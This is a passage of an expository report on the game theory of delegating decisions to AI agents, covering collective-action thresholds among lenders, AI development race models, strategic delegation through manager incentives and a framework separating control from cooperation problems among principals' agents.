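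The layoff trap's productivity result is sensitive to the same choice. By the comparison used earlier for workers, firms and buyers together, and with the extra goods valued at their market price, one more automated task is worthwhile if

ηw + p(φ − 1) > c + k*a*.

When AI produces 10% more than a person, the best automation rate for everyone together is about 18%, but firms choose 78%. When AI produces three times as much as a person, firms choose full automation, which is also best for everyone together, although the firms' joint profits would be highest at 35% automation.

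## Many principals and the limits of unilateral restraint

In the illustrative model, each lender bears a smaller share of the damage it causes as more lenders enter the market. Two lenders may therefore keep human review in conditions where ten would all drop it.

### The critical number of principals

Delegating is dominant when b + g is greater than H/n, which means that

n > H/(b + g).

Let b = 2, g = 3 and H = 24, so the critical number is 24/5 = 4.8. With four lenders, each would gain 5 by delegating and bear 6 of the resulting damage, so all four keep review and get 0. With five lenders, each would bear only 4.8 of it, so all five delegate and each gets 2 − 24 = −22. Adding the fifth lender lowers the other four's payoffs from 0 to −22, although the AI, the savings and the damage from each act of delegation are the same.

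In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a shared good to provide it alone. The four lenders are such a group, since each would keep review even if the others did not. In a large group, each member's share of the benefit is usually too small for this, so Olson expected large groups to provide too little of the good unless their members were individually compelled or rewarded.

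The layoff trap has a threshold of the same form. Firms automate only if their number exceeds ℓ/s, the lost demand divided by the saving. In the seven-firm example, ℓ is 0.35 and s is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.5 and even a single firm would automate. If AI cost 0.9 instead of 0.3, the saving would fall to 0.1 and the threshold would rise to 3.5, so firms would automate only if there were at least four of them.

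These thresholds assume that a larger group divides the same total damage. Lost sales are divided this way, but damage to a public good may not be. If each act of delegating harmed every lender by 4, however many lenders there were, H would equal 4n. Adding lenders would then raise the total damage from each act without changing any lender's choice, because each lender's own share would still be 4.

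### How large a coalition must be

Suppose *m* of the *n* principals agree to keep review while the rest go on delegating. Compared with a market where everyone delegates, each member avoids *m*H/n in damage. It also forgoes b and loses g(n − *m*)/(n − 1) to the outsiders. The members therefore gain if

*m*H/n > b + g(n − *m*)/(n − 1).

With ten lenders, b = 2, g = 3 and H = 8, at least five must restrain themselves together for each of them to benefit. Each of the five would avoid 4 in damage and give up about 3.7, whereas with only four, each would avoid 3.2 and give up 4.

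| Lenders that keep review | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each lender that delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −6.0 |
| 1 | −10.2 | −4.9 |
| 4 | −6.8 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −5.7 | −0.3 |
| 9 | −1.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

Whatever the size of the coalition, a member that leaves while the others stay gains b + g − H/n = 4.2. When five lenders restrain, each is only 0.3 better off than if none did, while each outsider is 5.7 better off. Every lender would therefore like the others to form a coalition while it stays out. The five could remove the incentive to leave by agreeing that the deal ends if any member leaves, provided that they would carry out the threat.

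In a market of a hundred lenders, the coalition would need 46 members. That share is slightly smaller than five out of ten, but many more lenders would have to agree, and each would gain 4.9 by leaving.

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such choices in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He plotted the payoff from each of two options against the number of people choosing it. He defined *k* as the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by giving up the option each prefers. For the ten lenders, *k* is five. His opening example is ice hockey, where many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players left to themselves skated without helmets, but in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets.

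This dilemma can arise without shared harm. A hockey player who takes off his helmet, for example, mostly endangers himself. If the added risk lowers his payoff by 2 and playing without a helmet gives him an advantage of 3 over players who wear one, then b = −2, g = 3 and H = 0. Each player gains 1 by removing his helmet, but each loses 2 when everyone does.

### Partial coalitions in the layoff trap

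Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask what happens if M of the N firms choose their automation together. Such a coalition counts the demand that its members take from each other but ignores the rest, so each member automates a share

(s − Mℓ/N)/k.

This exceeds the joint optimum by

ℓ(1 − M/N)/k,

which is why only an agreement among all the firms closes the gap. In the seven-firm example, a firm acting alone automates 65% of its work, a coalition of four automates 50%, and all seven together automate 35%. The formula covers only the members. With four members, the three outsiders stay at 65%, and the average across the industry is 56%.

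An agreement between just two firms benefits both, whereas the lenders needed five. If both firms cut automation from 65% to 60%, each loses about 0.001 per unit of work from its own cut and gains about 0.003 from its partner's. Firms lose little from their first cuts because the last tasks they automated were barely worth automating. The lenders, by contrast, had to choose between full review and none, and every act of delegating was worth the same to them. Small agreements are therefore more promising when principals can give up their least valuable delegation first.

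Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still expect the full coalition not to form, because a member gains by breaking the agreement even if everyone else honours it. Each firm's effect on any one rival is too small to prompt negotiation. Firms cannot observe or verify how much their rivals have automated, so they cannot write a contract about it. Automation is also costly to reverse, so later retaliation would not undo a breach.

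### More teams in a race to build AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how the number of competitors affects the danger of a race to develop AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

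Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. By lowering its safety slightly, by an amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(e·n),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. More teams and greater enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

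Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is dangerous. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
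| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity is low, the risk can be lower if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill at μ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

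Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of those resources from safety to speed. They also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only below a critical market size, and that above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

An example, separate from their model, shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner gains 10 if it succeeds, and every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. At a 40% risk of catastrophe, winning has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Letting an equally risky rival win has an expected value of −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody will, each would rather be the winner. Dziuda gives the same reason in a UChicago Harris article (2026), saying that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part,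 so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation for selfish reasons, because common rules relieve them of the pressure to keep pace.

In their model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. This increases the risk when the number of firms is above the critical size, but with fewer firms it can make the race safer because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety.

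*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all of them. A lab speeds up as long as its gain from finishing a month earlier exceeds its 1/N share of the added danger. With three labs, that gain is 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff, of which 2.5 percentage points come from better odds of beating its rivals. Each lab therefore accepts added danger of up to three times its gain, or about 8.3% per month saved. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would accept only 0.25%, because the improvements in their odds of winning cancel out when all the labs speed up together.

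In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Under the common rule it is 6%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at an assumed speed. The scenario also assumes that the industry's total danger at any given speed stays the same as labs join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

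### "If we do not, someone else will"

Principals often defend delegating, or racing, by saying that a rival would do it anyway. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version of this argument, according to which nobody can leave the race because the winner takes everything. To show that restraint makes no difference, the argument needs three premises:

1. Rivals will delegate whatever this principal does.
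2. Rivals will take over the decisions that this principal refuses to delegate.
3. Those decisions will do at least as much harm in the rivals' hands.

In the illustrative model, Ash's rivals delegate regardless of what Ash does, but they don't take over its decisions, so Ash's restraint is not futile. If Ash is the only one of ten lenders to keep review, it loses 4.2, but its nine rivals gain 10.2 between them, a net gain of 6 for the group.

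Now suppose that some of Ash's borrowers move to lenders that answer faster, taking a fraction *r* of Ash's decisions with them. Those decisions go unreviewed after all, with the same savings and the same damage as before. The group's gain from Ash's restraint shrinks to

(1 − *r*)(H − b).

If 40% of the decisions move (*r* = 0.4), the gain falls from 6 to 3.6. It disappears only if all of them move. Restraint could do harm if the decisions went to more careless rivals, but at that share, each decision that moved would have to cause more than 17 in damage instead of 8.

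Full replacement happens in some markets. When several trading firms race for the same mispriced share, a firm that holds back leaves the trade to the next fastest, so its restraint changes only who gets the money. A lender whose borrowers all choose the fastest answer would be in much the same position and might not survive over time. But a lender with loyal borrowers, or borrowers who can wait a day, keeps most of its files under review.

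Restraint can matter even when somebody else will certainly build the technology. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if one team withdraws, one of the others always wins. With μ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from five teams to four still lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 50%, because each remaining team faces less competition. With e = 0.5, the risk falls from 20% to zero, and the team that withdraws has an expected payoff of 0.5, slightly more than the 0.48 it would have by staying. Withdrawing is better for that team only if the others know it has really left and it cares only moderately about who wins.

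### When restraint changes what others do

When every act does equal harm, Ash's choice never affects what its rivals do. Where the harm has a threshold, one principal can be decisive. In the earlier example, keeping review cost a lender 5, and all ten lenders gained 6 if at least six kept it. If a lender is unsure how many others will keep review, it should keep its own for its own sake only if it sees more than a five-in-six chance of being the sixth. A chance of one in thirty is enough to make keeping review worthwhile for the group. The group gains 60 if the lender is decisive and loses only b = 2 if it isn't, because rivals receive the relative gain the lender gives up.

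Restraint can also prompt rivals to reciprocate if each prefers to stop when the others do. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote these remarks and model two firms that can stop developing AI but cannot restart once they have stopped. In the model, the danger depends on the more advanced firm and ends only when both have stopped.

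While the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the danger is large enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Faster detection shortens the race, but each firm would still prefer that the other stop first.

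Lenders would have trouble sending such a signal. Birch can see how quickly Ash answers, but can't tell whether a slow answer comes from careful review or a slow computer.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of unsafe play. Other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move. After a safe move, participants were more likely to switch to safe play. But participants also took more risks when they fell behind, so someone who holds back alone is increasingly tempted to abandon restraint. The evidence is tentative because these patterns came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. Each participant also faced only one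 rival.

UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to more safety. Gan finds that with three or more labs, this depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may speed up if it is too small. When one lab slows down, its rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But with more than one rival, an extra month's lead also improves each rival's odds by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. If one of N equal labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps without winning. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but it must be worth more than three times as much with three labs and more than fifteen times with five. In Gan's main scenario, which has three labs, the other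 two only partly match a large slowdown by one, and risk falls much less than under a common rule.

A careful principal might also change what customers and regulators expect. If borrowers who had seen Ash's careful review began to demand the same from other lenders, careful lenders would gain the advantage v described earlier. With ten lenders and H = 8, restraint is worthwhile only if v exceeds 4.2, compared with 1 when there are two lenders. A public body can set an example without needing to profit from it. UChicago Harris reports that a government AI project designed for safety could encourage private competitors to be more cautious.

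Finally, rivals may be waiting to see what happens to the first firm that acts. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, especially when their systems rely on similar technology. But firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from an experiment at a rival's expense. If Birch is waiting to see whether Ash's agent makes bad loans, Ash's decision to keep its loan officers may delay delegation at both lenders.

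## Delegation as a way to commit against rivals

A lender can influence its rivals through the goals it gives its agent. So far, Ash's agent has always pursued Ash's interests, but Ash may earn more by giving it a different goal, provided Birch knows about that goal.

### Gaining by giving up a choice

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains the idea with the sale of a house. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. If the buyer merely says they won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe them. But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

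An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. The principal can give it instructions that the other side can see and nobody can change in time, as when a board authorises its buyer to spend up to $16,000 and will not meet again for months. Or the agent can have reasons of its own to be tough. An insurance company can threaten to sue over an accident more convincingly than the driver can, because it must carry out its threats to protect its reputation in later cases. In a 1960 book, Schelling concluded that "it may also be rational for a rational player to select irrational agents", a line quoted in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019).

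### Managers who want to sell more

Vickers (1985) applied this idea to competing firms. Fershtman and Judd (1987) developed it, as did Sklivas (1987) in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. In their models, each firm's owner decides how to reward a manager, and the managers then compete. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. Here "delegation" means handing decisions to a manager whose goals differ from the owner's, whether or not anyone reviews those decisions.

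Suppose that managers at Ash and Birch decide how many loans to make, q_A and q_B. The more they lend in total, the less each lender earns per loan after costs. This margin is

30 − q_A − q_B.

Each owner can announce a bonus z for every loan. The models treat the manager's pay as too small to affect the owner's profit, so the bonus matters only because it makes the manager value each loan at z more than its margin. Ash's manager therefore maximises (30 − q_A − q_B + z_A)q_A, which gives the best response

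q_A = (30 + z_A − q_B)/2.

With no bonuses, each manager makes 10 loans. The margin is 10, and each owner earns 100.

If only Ash pays a bonus, solving the two best responses together gives

q_A = (30 + 2z_A)/3 and q_B = (30 − z_A)/3.

Raising the bonus by 3 leads Ash to make two more loans and Birch one fewer. Birch's manager cuts back because Ash's extra lending lowers the margin. Ash's profit is highest at a bonus of 7.5. Ash then makes 15 loans and Birch 7.5, at a margin of 7.5, so Ash earns 112.5 and Birch 56.25.

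If both owners pay bonuses, each owner's best bonus is a quarter of the difference between 30 and the other's bonus, so both choose 6. Each lender makes 12 loans at a margin of 6 and earns 72.

| | Birch pays no bonus | Birch pays a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash pays no bonus** | 100, 100 | 56.25, 112.5 |
| **Ash pays a bonus** | 112.5, 56.25 | 72, 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ash and Birch each earn more by paying a bonus, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither paid one than if both did.

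Ash could not get the same result by announcing that it will make 15 loans. If Birch cut its lending to 7.5, Ash's most profitable number of loans would be 11.25. Birch knows this, so it would not believe the announcement. A manager with a bonus of 7.5, however, does want to make 15 loans.

Borrowers benefit from the owners' dilemma. When both owners pay bonuses, total lending rises from 20 to 24 and the margin falls from 10 to 6. The owners together lose 56, while borrowers gain 88. An agreement to pay managers only for profit would therefore cost borrowers more than the owners would gain.

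The dilemma also depends on who sets the bonus. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let managers bargain with owners over the bonus. A manager with enough bargaining power gets a larger bonus than is good for the owner. When the two firms' products are identical and managers have more than a third of the bargaining power, an owner no longer gains by being the only one to pay a bonus, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Owners do not bargain with software over its goals, so an owner who can set those goals freely is closer to the owner in the original models.

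### Competition over prices

The result reverses if the lenders set their margins and let borrowers choose between them. Suppose the two lenders' loans are similar but not identical, so that an extra loan by Birch lowers Ash's margin by only 80% as much as an extra loan by Ash does. The number of loans Ash makes is then

(6 − Ash's margin + 0.8 × Birch's margin)/0.36.

Managers who care only about profit both charge a margin of 5, and each owner earns 69.4. If Ash charged more, Birch's best response would be to charge more too, which would send some borrowers back to Ash. Each owner therefore wants a manager who charges more than a profit-minded one would, and can get one by penalising the manager for each loan instead of paying a bonus. If both owners do this, the best penalty is about 2.2 per loan, and the margin rises to 6.8.

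| | Birch sets no penalty | Birch sets a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash sets no penalty** | 69.4, 69.4 | 83.1, 72.1 |
| **Ash sets a penalty** | 72.1, 83.1 | 87.8, 87.8 |

Setting a penalty is again the dominant strategy, but now both owners are better off when both set one. If setting a penalty counts as cooperating, this is a harmony game for the owners. Borrowers lose about 49, which is more than the owners' combined gain of 37.

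Economists call the lenders' choices *strategic substitutes* if an increase by one leads its rival to cut back, as with the number of loans, and *strategic complements* if it leads the rival to increase too, as with margins. An owner wants an aggressive manager when the choices are substitutes and a gentle one when they are complements. So Sklivas finds that strategic delegation brings markets closer to perfect competition when firms compete over quantities, and closer to collusion when they compete over prices.

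The effect of strategic delegation on owners can depend on the structure of the market. *The endogeneous choice of delegation in a duopoly with outsourcing* (Fanti and Scrimitore, 2017) studies a firm that sells its rival an essential input. In this setting, delegation benefits both owners when the firms compete over quantities, but creates a prisoner's dilemma when they compete over prices.

The type of contract matters too. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, let owners reward or penalise managers for the rival firm's profit. They find that this gives owners enough control to make price and quantity competition lead to the same outcome. With nearly identical products and the same maximum margin of 30, each owner would earn about 84. With managers who simply maximise their own firm's profit, each owner would earn 100 under quantity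 competition and almost nothing under price competition.

Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, warn that owners could use such contracts to imitate a cartel without making an agreement. They cite Aggarwal and Samwick's data, in which managers' pay tended to rise with rivals' profits, even in industries where the theory predicts the opposite. Delbono and Lambertini therefore want competition authorities to look at contracts that reward managers for a rival's success. The same concern would apply to an AI agent instructed to value a rival's profit.

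### What rivals can see

A bonus changes Birch's behaviour only if Birch knows about it. If Ash keeps its bonus secret, Birch expects Ash to make 10 loans and makes 10 itself. With a secret bonus of 6, Ash's manager makes 13 loans, the margin falls to 7, and Ash earns 91 instead of 100. Ash is better off paying no bonus, and so is Birch. Secrecy therefore removes the owners' dilemma when they compete over quantities, at the borrowers' expense. When they compete over prices, borrowers benefit from secrecy because the owners lose their gain.

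*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) generalises this argument. Hidden contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing an agent, and if principal and agent value income and effort in the same way. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. A term that a principal includes for another reason, such as sharing risk with the agent, may then also commit the agent against rivals.

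Sometimes a rival can see that a principal has hired an agent but not what the contract contains. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which one player proposes how to divide $6 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The first player can offer the second only $1 or $5. A second player without an agent will accept $1, so the first player offers $1.

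Now suppose the second player can spend $1 to hire an agent. One possible contract pays the agent for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, and another pays it for accepting any offer. The first player sees the agent but not the contract. Nobody would spend $1 on an agent just to accept an offer of $1, so the first player can infer that the agent will refuse $1 and offer $5. The second player ends up with $4 instead of $1. This depends on the first player reasoning in this way and on the second player being unable to change the contract later. There is also an equilibrium in which the second player hires nobody, because the first player would treat the hiring as a mistake and still offer $1.

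Visible contracts can also support cooperation. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show that if everyone knows the agents' contracts, those contracts can be written to make any Pareto optimal outcome the only equilibrium without empty threats. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no player could do better without another doing worse. In the lending example with quantities, one such outcome is for each lender to make 7.5 loans and earn 112.5.

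In a prisoner's dilemma, each principal could likewise instruct its agent to cooperate only if the other agent has the same instruction. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes a widespread intuition that players who can see each other's strategies could cooperate this way. The instructions need careful wording, because two agents that each wait to learn the other's decision may never decide.

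Some evidence from real firms suggests that visibility matters. Potters and Yang cite a 2018 study by Bloomfield of industries in which firms compete over quantities. Firms in more concentrated industries tied executives' pay to revenue more often, but only after the law required companies to disclose how they paid their executives.

### Experiments with owners and managers

*Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) tested the quantity model with 72 students in Berlin. Two owners each chose between paying a manager for profit alone and adding a sales bonus. Everyone saw the contracts before the managers chose how much to produce. The experiment's three versions differed in how often managers made decisions and whether they faced the same rival throughout. In theory every owner should have offered the bonus, but they did so in only 16% to 27% of cases.

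The managers' behaviour explains this. When only one firm paid a bonus, the other firm's manager should have cut output to 16, but produced between 20.6 and 23 on average. The manager with the bonus should have produced 28, but produced between 23.9 and 26.3. Managers without a bonus kept their output high even though this cost them money. Given this behaviour, an owner did better by paying no bonus, whatever the other owner did, so the owners no longer faced a prisoner's dilemma. Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their rivals.

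Potters and Yang got a different result with 180 participants in the Netherlands. Each principal chose how much weight its agent would put on each of the two principals' payoffs. The weights summed to 1, so an agent that put a weight of 1.4 on its own principal's payoff put −0.4 on the other's.

| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted weight on own principal's payoff | 1.4 | 0.6 |
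| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Predicted payoff if agents share their principals' goals | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Predicted payoff if principals choose the best weights | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Average payoff of principals | 64.5 | 44.6 |

In this experiment, principals facing strategic substitutes made their agents aggressive and ended up worse off, as the theory predicts. With strategic complements, the theory predicts that principals benefit by making their agents more cooperative, but most did the opposite and the benefit did not appear. The agents already cooperated more than their incentives implied, so principals had little reason to encourage cooperation.

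Potters and Yang also saw agents in weaker positions punish aggressive ones, though not enough to make aggression unprofitable. In another experiment, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), owners preferred contracts that rewarded managers for outperforming the rival firm, but the contract terms did not affect output as predicted.

### When the agent is software

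An owner can program an agent to value each loan at 7.5 more than its margin, and the agent will not resent a rival that earns more. The owner can also program it never to make fewer than 10 loans. If Birch's agent visibly had this rule, a bonus of 6 at Ash would lower Ash's profit from 100 to 91, just as a secret bonus would. Birch could therefore choose the stubbornness that undermined the theory in Berlin. Faulty training will also give some agents unusual goals that no principal chose.

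*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at showing each other how they work and at making commitments that depend on what others do. But even if Ash published its agent's instructions, Birch would still need to know that Ash was using that version and that the agent followed it. Instructions only partly determine the behaviour of an agent built on a large AI model. Birch could learn more by testing the same product, if both lenders bought it from one vendor, or by watching how Ash lends over several months.

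Using an AI agent is by itself a weak signal of toughness. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, the first player infers that the agent is tough because hiring it would otherwise be a waste of money. But Ash has another obvious reason to use AI, since it costs less than loan officers. Katz's exception may be more relevant. If a vendor tunes its standard product to approve many loans and Birch knows this, the product could commit Ash to approving many loans even though Ash bought it only to save money.

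Software is also easy to change without anyone noticing. Suppose Birch has cut its lending to 7.5 because Ash's agent has a bonus of 7.5. Ash can then raise its profit from 112.5 to 126.6 by secretly deleting the bonus and making 11.25 loans. If Birch expects this, it will not cut its lending in the first place. An owner competing on price faces the same temptation, because secretly removing the penalty would raise its profit from 87.8 to about 91.

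Ash could make the commitment believable by letting an outside party control changes to the agent. Schelling saw a weakness in such arrangements. In the house sale, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. Similarly, giving a vendor control of Ash's agent makes the commitment believable only if neither Ash nor Birch can persuade the vendor to change the agent.

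In the models, owners set the bonuses before managers act, so instructions must change more slowly than the decisions they govern. If Ash can rewrite its agent's goals as quickly as the agent makes loans, the bonus commits Ash to nothing. But if the instructions stay fixed, a fast agent can punish a rival sooner. Suppose the lenders have each settled on 7.5 loans a month and Ash raises its lending to 11.25. Ash earns an extra 14.1 a month until Birch responds. Once Birch returns to 10 loans and Ash does the same, Ash earns 12.5 a month less than it did under the arrangement. If Birch's agent can see Ash's lending and respond within a day, Ash has almost nothing to gain from the increase. Borrowers would suffer, because the two lenders would keep making a total of 15 loans a month instead of 20.

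Commitment can also give a principal a reason to weaken human review. If a loan officer can overrule Ash's agent, the officer can cut lending back to 11.25 after Birch has backed down, so Birch has less reason to back down. Ash could gain up to 12.5 by visibly removing the officer's authority. This motive does not arise in the basic delegation game, where Birch's best choice does not depend on what Ash does, but it does in chicken, where the harm comes only if both lenders delegate. If Ash dismisses its loan officers first and Birch sees that Ash cannot quickly replace them, Birch will keep its own officers. But if both lenders dismiss their officers before either learns what the other has done, both get their worst outcome.

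## How misaligned agents and failed cooperation combine

An owner who pays an agent a sales bonus deliberately gives it a goal that differs from the owner's. Imperfect training can also give agents goals that nobody chose. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models what happens when several principals each delegate to such an agent. It separates *control* problems, where an agent does not act as its principal would want, from *cooperation* problems, where the agents work badly together even if each serves its own principal.

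### Two games over the same actions

In the basic delegation game above, principals choose whether to delegate. Sourbut and colleagues use "delegation game" for the stage after that choice, when each principal has one agent and only the agents act. Their game has two sets of payoffs for the same actions. The *agents' game* gives the agents' payoffs, which determine what they do, and the *principals' game* gives the principals' payoffs, which determine how good the result is.

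In the example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving vehicles each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A vehicle gets a payoff of 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront road. If both take the same road, congestion reduces each vehicle's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. The passengers have their own preferences between the roads.

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Payoffs to the vehicles | Payoffs to the passengers |
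|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The autobahn is the dominant strategy for each vehicle, so both take it. The vehicles then average 3 and the passengers 2.5.

*Welfare* here means the players' average payoff. *Maximal welfare* is the highest average that any outcome provides. For the vehicles it is 4, when they take different roads. *Ideal welfare* is the average if every player could get its favourite outcome at once. For the vehicles it is 6, which they cannot reach because each would have to be alone on the autobahn. Unlike their misaligned vehicles, the passengers agree that the best outcome is for Vehicle 1 to take the beachfront and Vehicle 2 the autobahn, so their maximal and ideal welfare are both 5.

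Better cooperation between the vehicles might help the passengers only a little. If the vehicles take different roads, they average 4 either way, but the passengers average 5 or 3 depending on which vehicle takes the autobahn. Giving each vehicle its passenger's preferences would not guarantee the best outcome either. If Vehicle 1 were on the autobahn and Vehicle 2 on the beachfront, neither could gain by switching alone, so the passengers could keep averaging only 3.

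### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment (how similar the players' preferences are) and capability (how well the agents pursue them). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 1 − D/2 |
| Individual capability (IC) | An agent's choice with its best and worst replies to the others | (achieved − worst)/(best − worst) |
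| Collective alignment (CA) | Each agent's preferences with those of the agents as a group | 1 − weighted average of the agents' distances from the group |
| Collective capability (CC) | The agents' welfare with what they could reach by cooperating | Welfare is at least w_ε + CC·(w★ − w₀) |

In the first formula, D is the distance between two sets of payoffs on a common scale. Doubling all of a player's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, does not change what the player prefers. The calculation therefore subtracts a midpoint from the payoffs and divides the results by their overall size, which measures the strength of the preferences.

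Vehicle 1's payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0 have a midpoint of 3 and differ from it by at most 3, so they normalize to 0, 1, −1/3 and −1. Passenger 1's payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and 3 normalize to −1, 0, 1 and 0. The two normalized lists differ by at most 4/3, which gives Vehicle 1 an individual alignment of 1/3. Vehicle 2's individual alignment is 5/6. Using the largest difference keeps the arithmetic simple, but Sourbut and colleagues' general definition requires a stricter measure of distance, so that only exactly opposite preferences score zero.

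Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares about the agents' total payoff, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. In the example, collective alignment is 1/3.

Capability depends on how the agents play. If Vehicle 2 takes the autobahn, Vehicle 1's two replies are worth 3 and 2, so Vehicle 1 has a capability of 0.9 if it averages 2.9. In the formula for collective capability (CC), w★ is maximal welfare, w₀ is welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest welfare in any equilibrium that allows for the agents' individual errors. Two faultless vehicles average at least 3 + CC. Collective capability covers any means of cooperating, including communication, shared norms and binding commitments.

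### Good agents, bad outcomes

Principals can do very badly even with perfect control of their agents. Suppose two agents want exactly what their principals want, always choose their best reply, and face a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1, R = 0.99, P = 0.01 and S = 0. Both defect, so the principals average 0.01 instead of 0.99, a loss of 98% of the payoff range. Sourbut and colleagues prove that other payoffs can bring this loss as close to 100% as one likes. For Ash and Birch, with b = 2, g = 3 and H = 8, payoffs range from −7 to 1 and mutual delegation gives −6 instead of 0, a loss of 75% of the range.

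The paper uses the Traveller's Dilemma to prove that nearly identical interests do not guarantee a good outcome either. In the classic version, two travellers who have lost identical luggage each claim between $2 and $100. If their claims differ, both receive the lower amount, plus $2 for the traveller who claimed it and minus $2 for the other. If both claim $100, each gets $100, but a traveller who claims $99 instead gets $101. Each wants to undercut the other by a dollar, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Their payoffs never differ by more than $4, yet each ends up with $2 when both could have had $100. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment and the share of the range that the travellers lose both approach 1.

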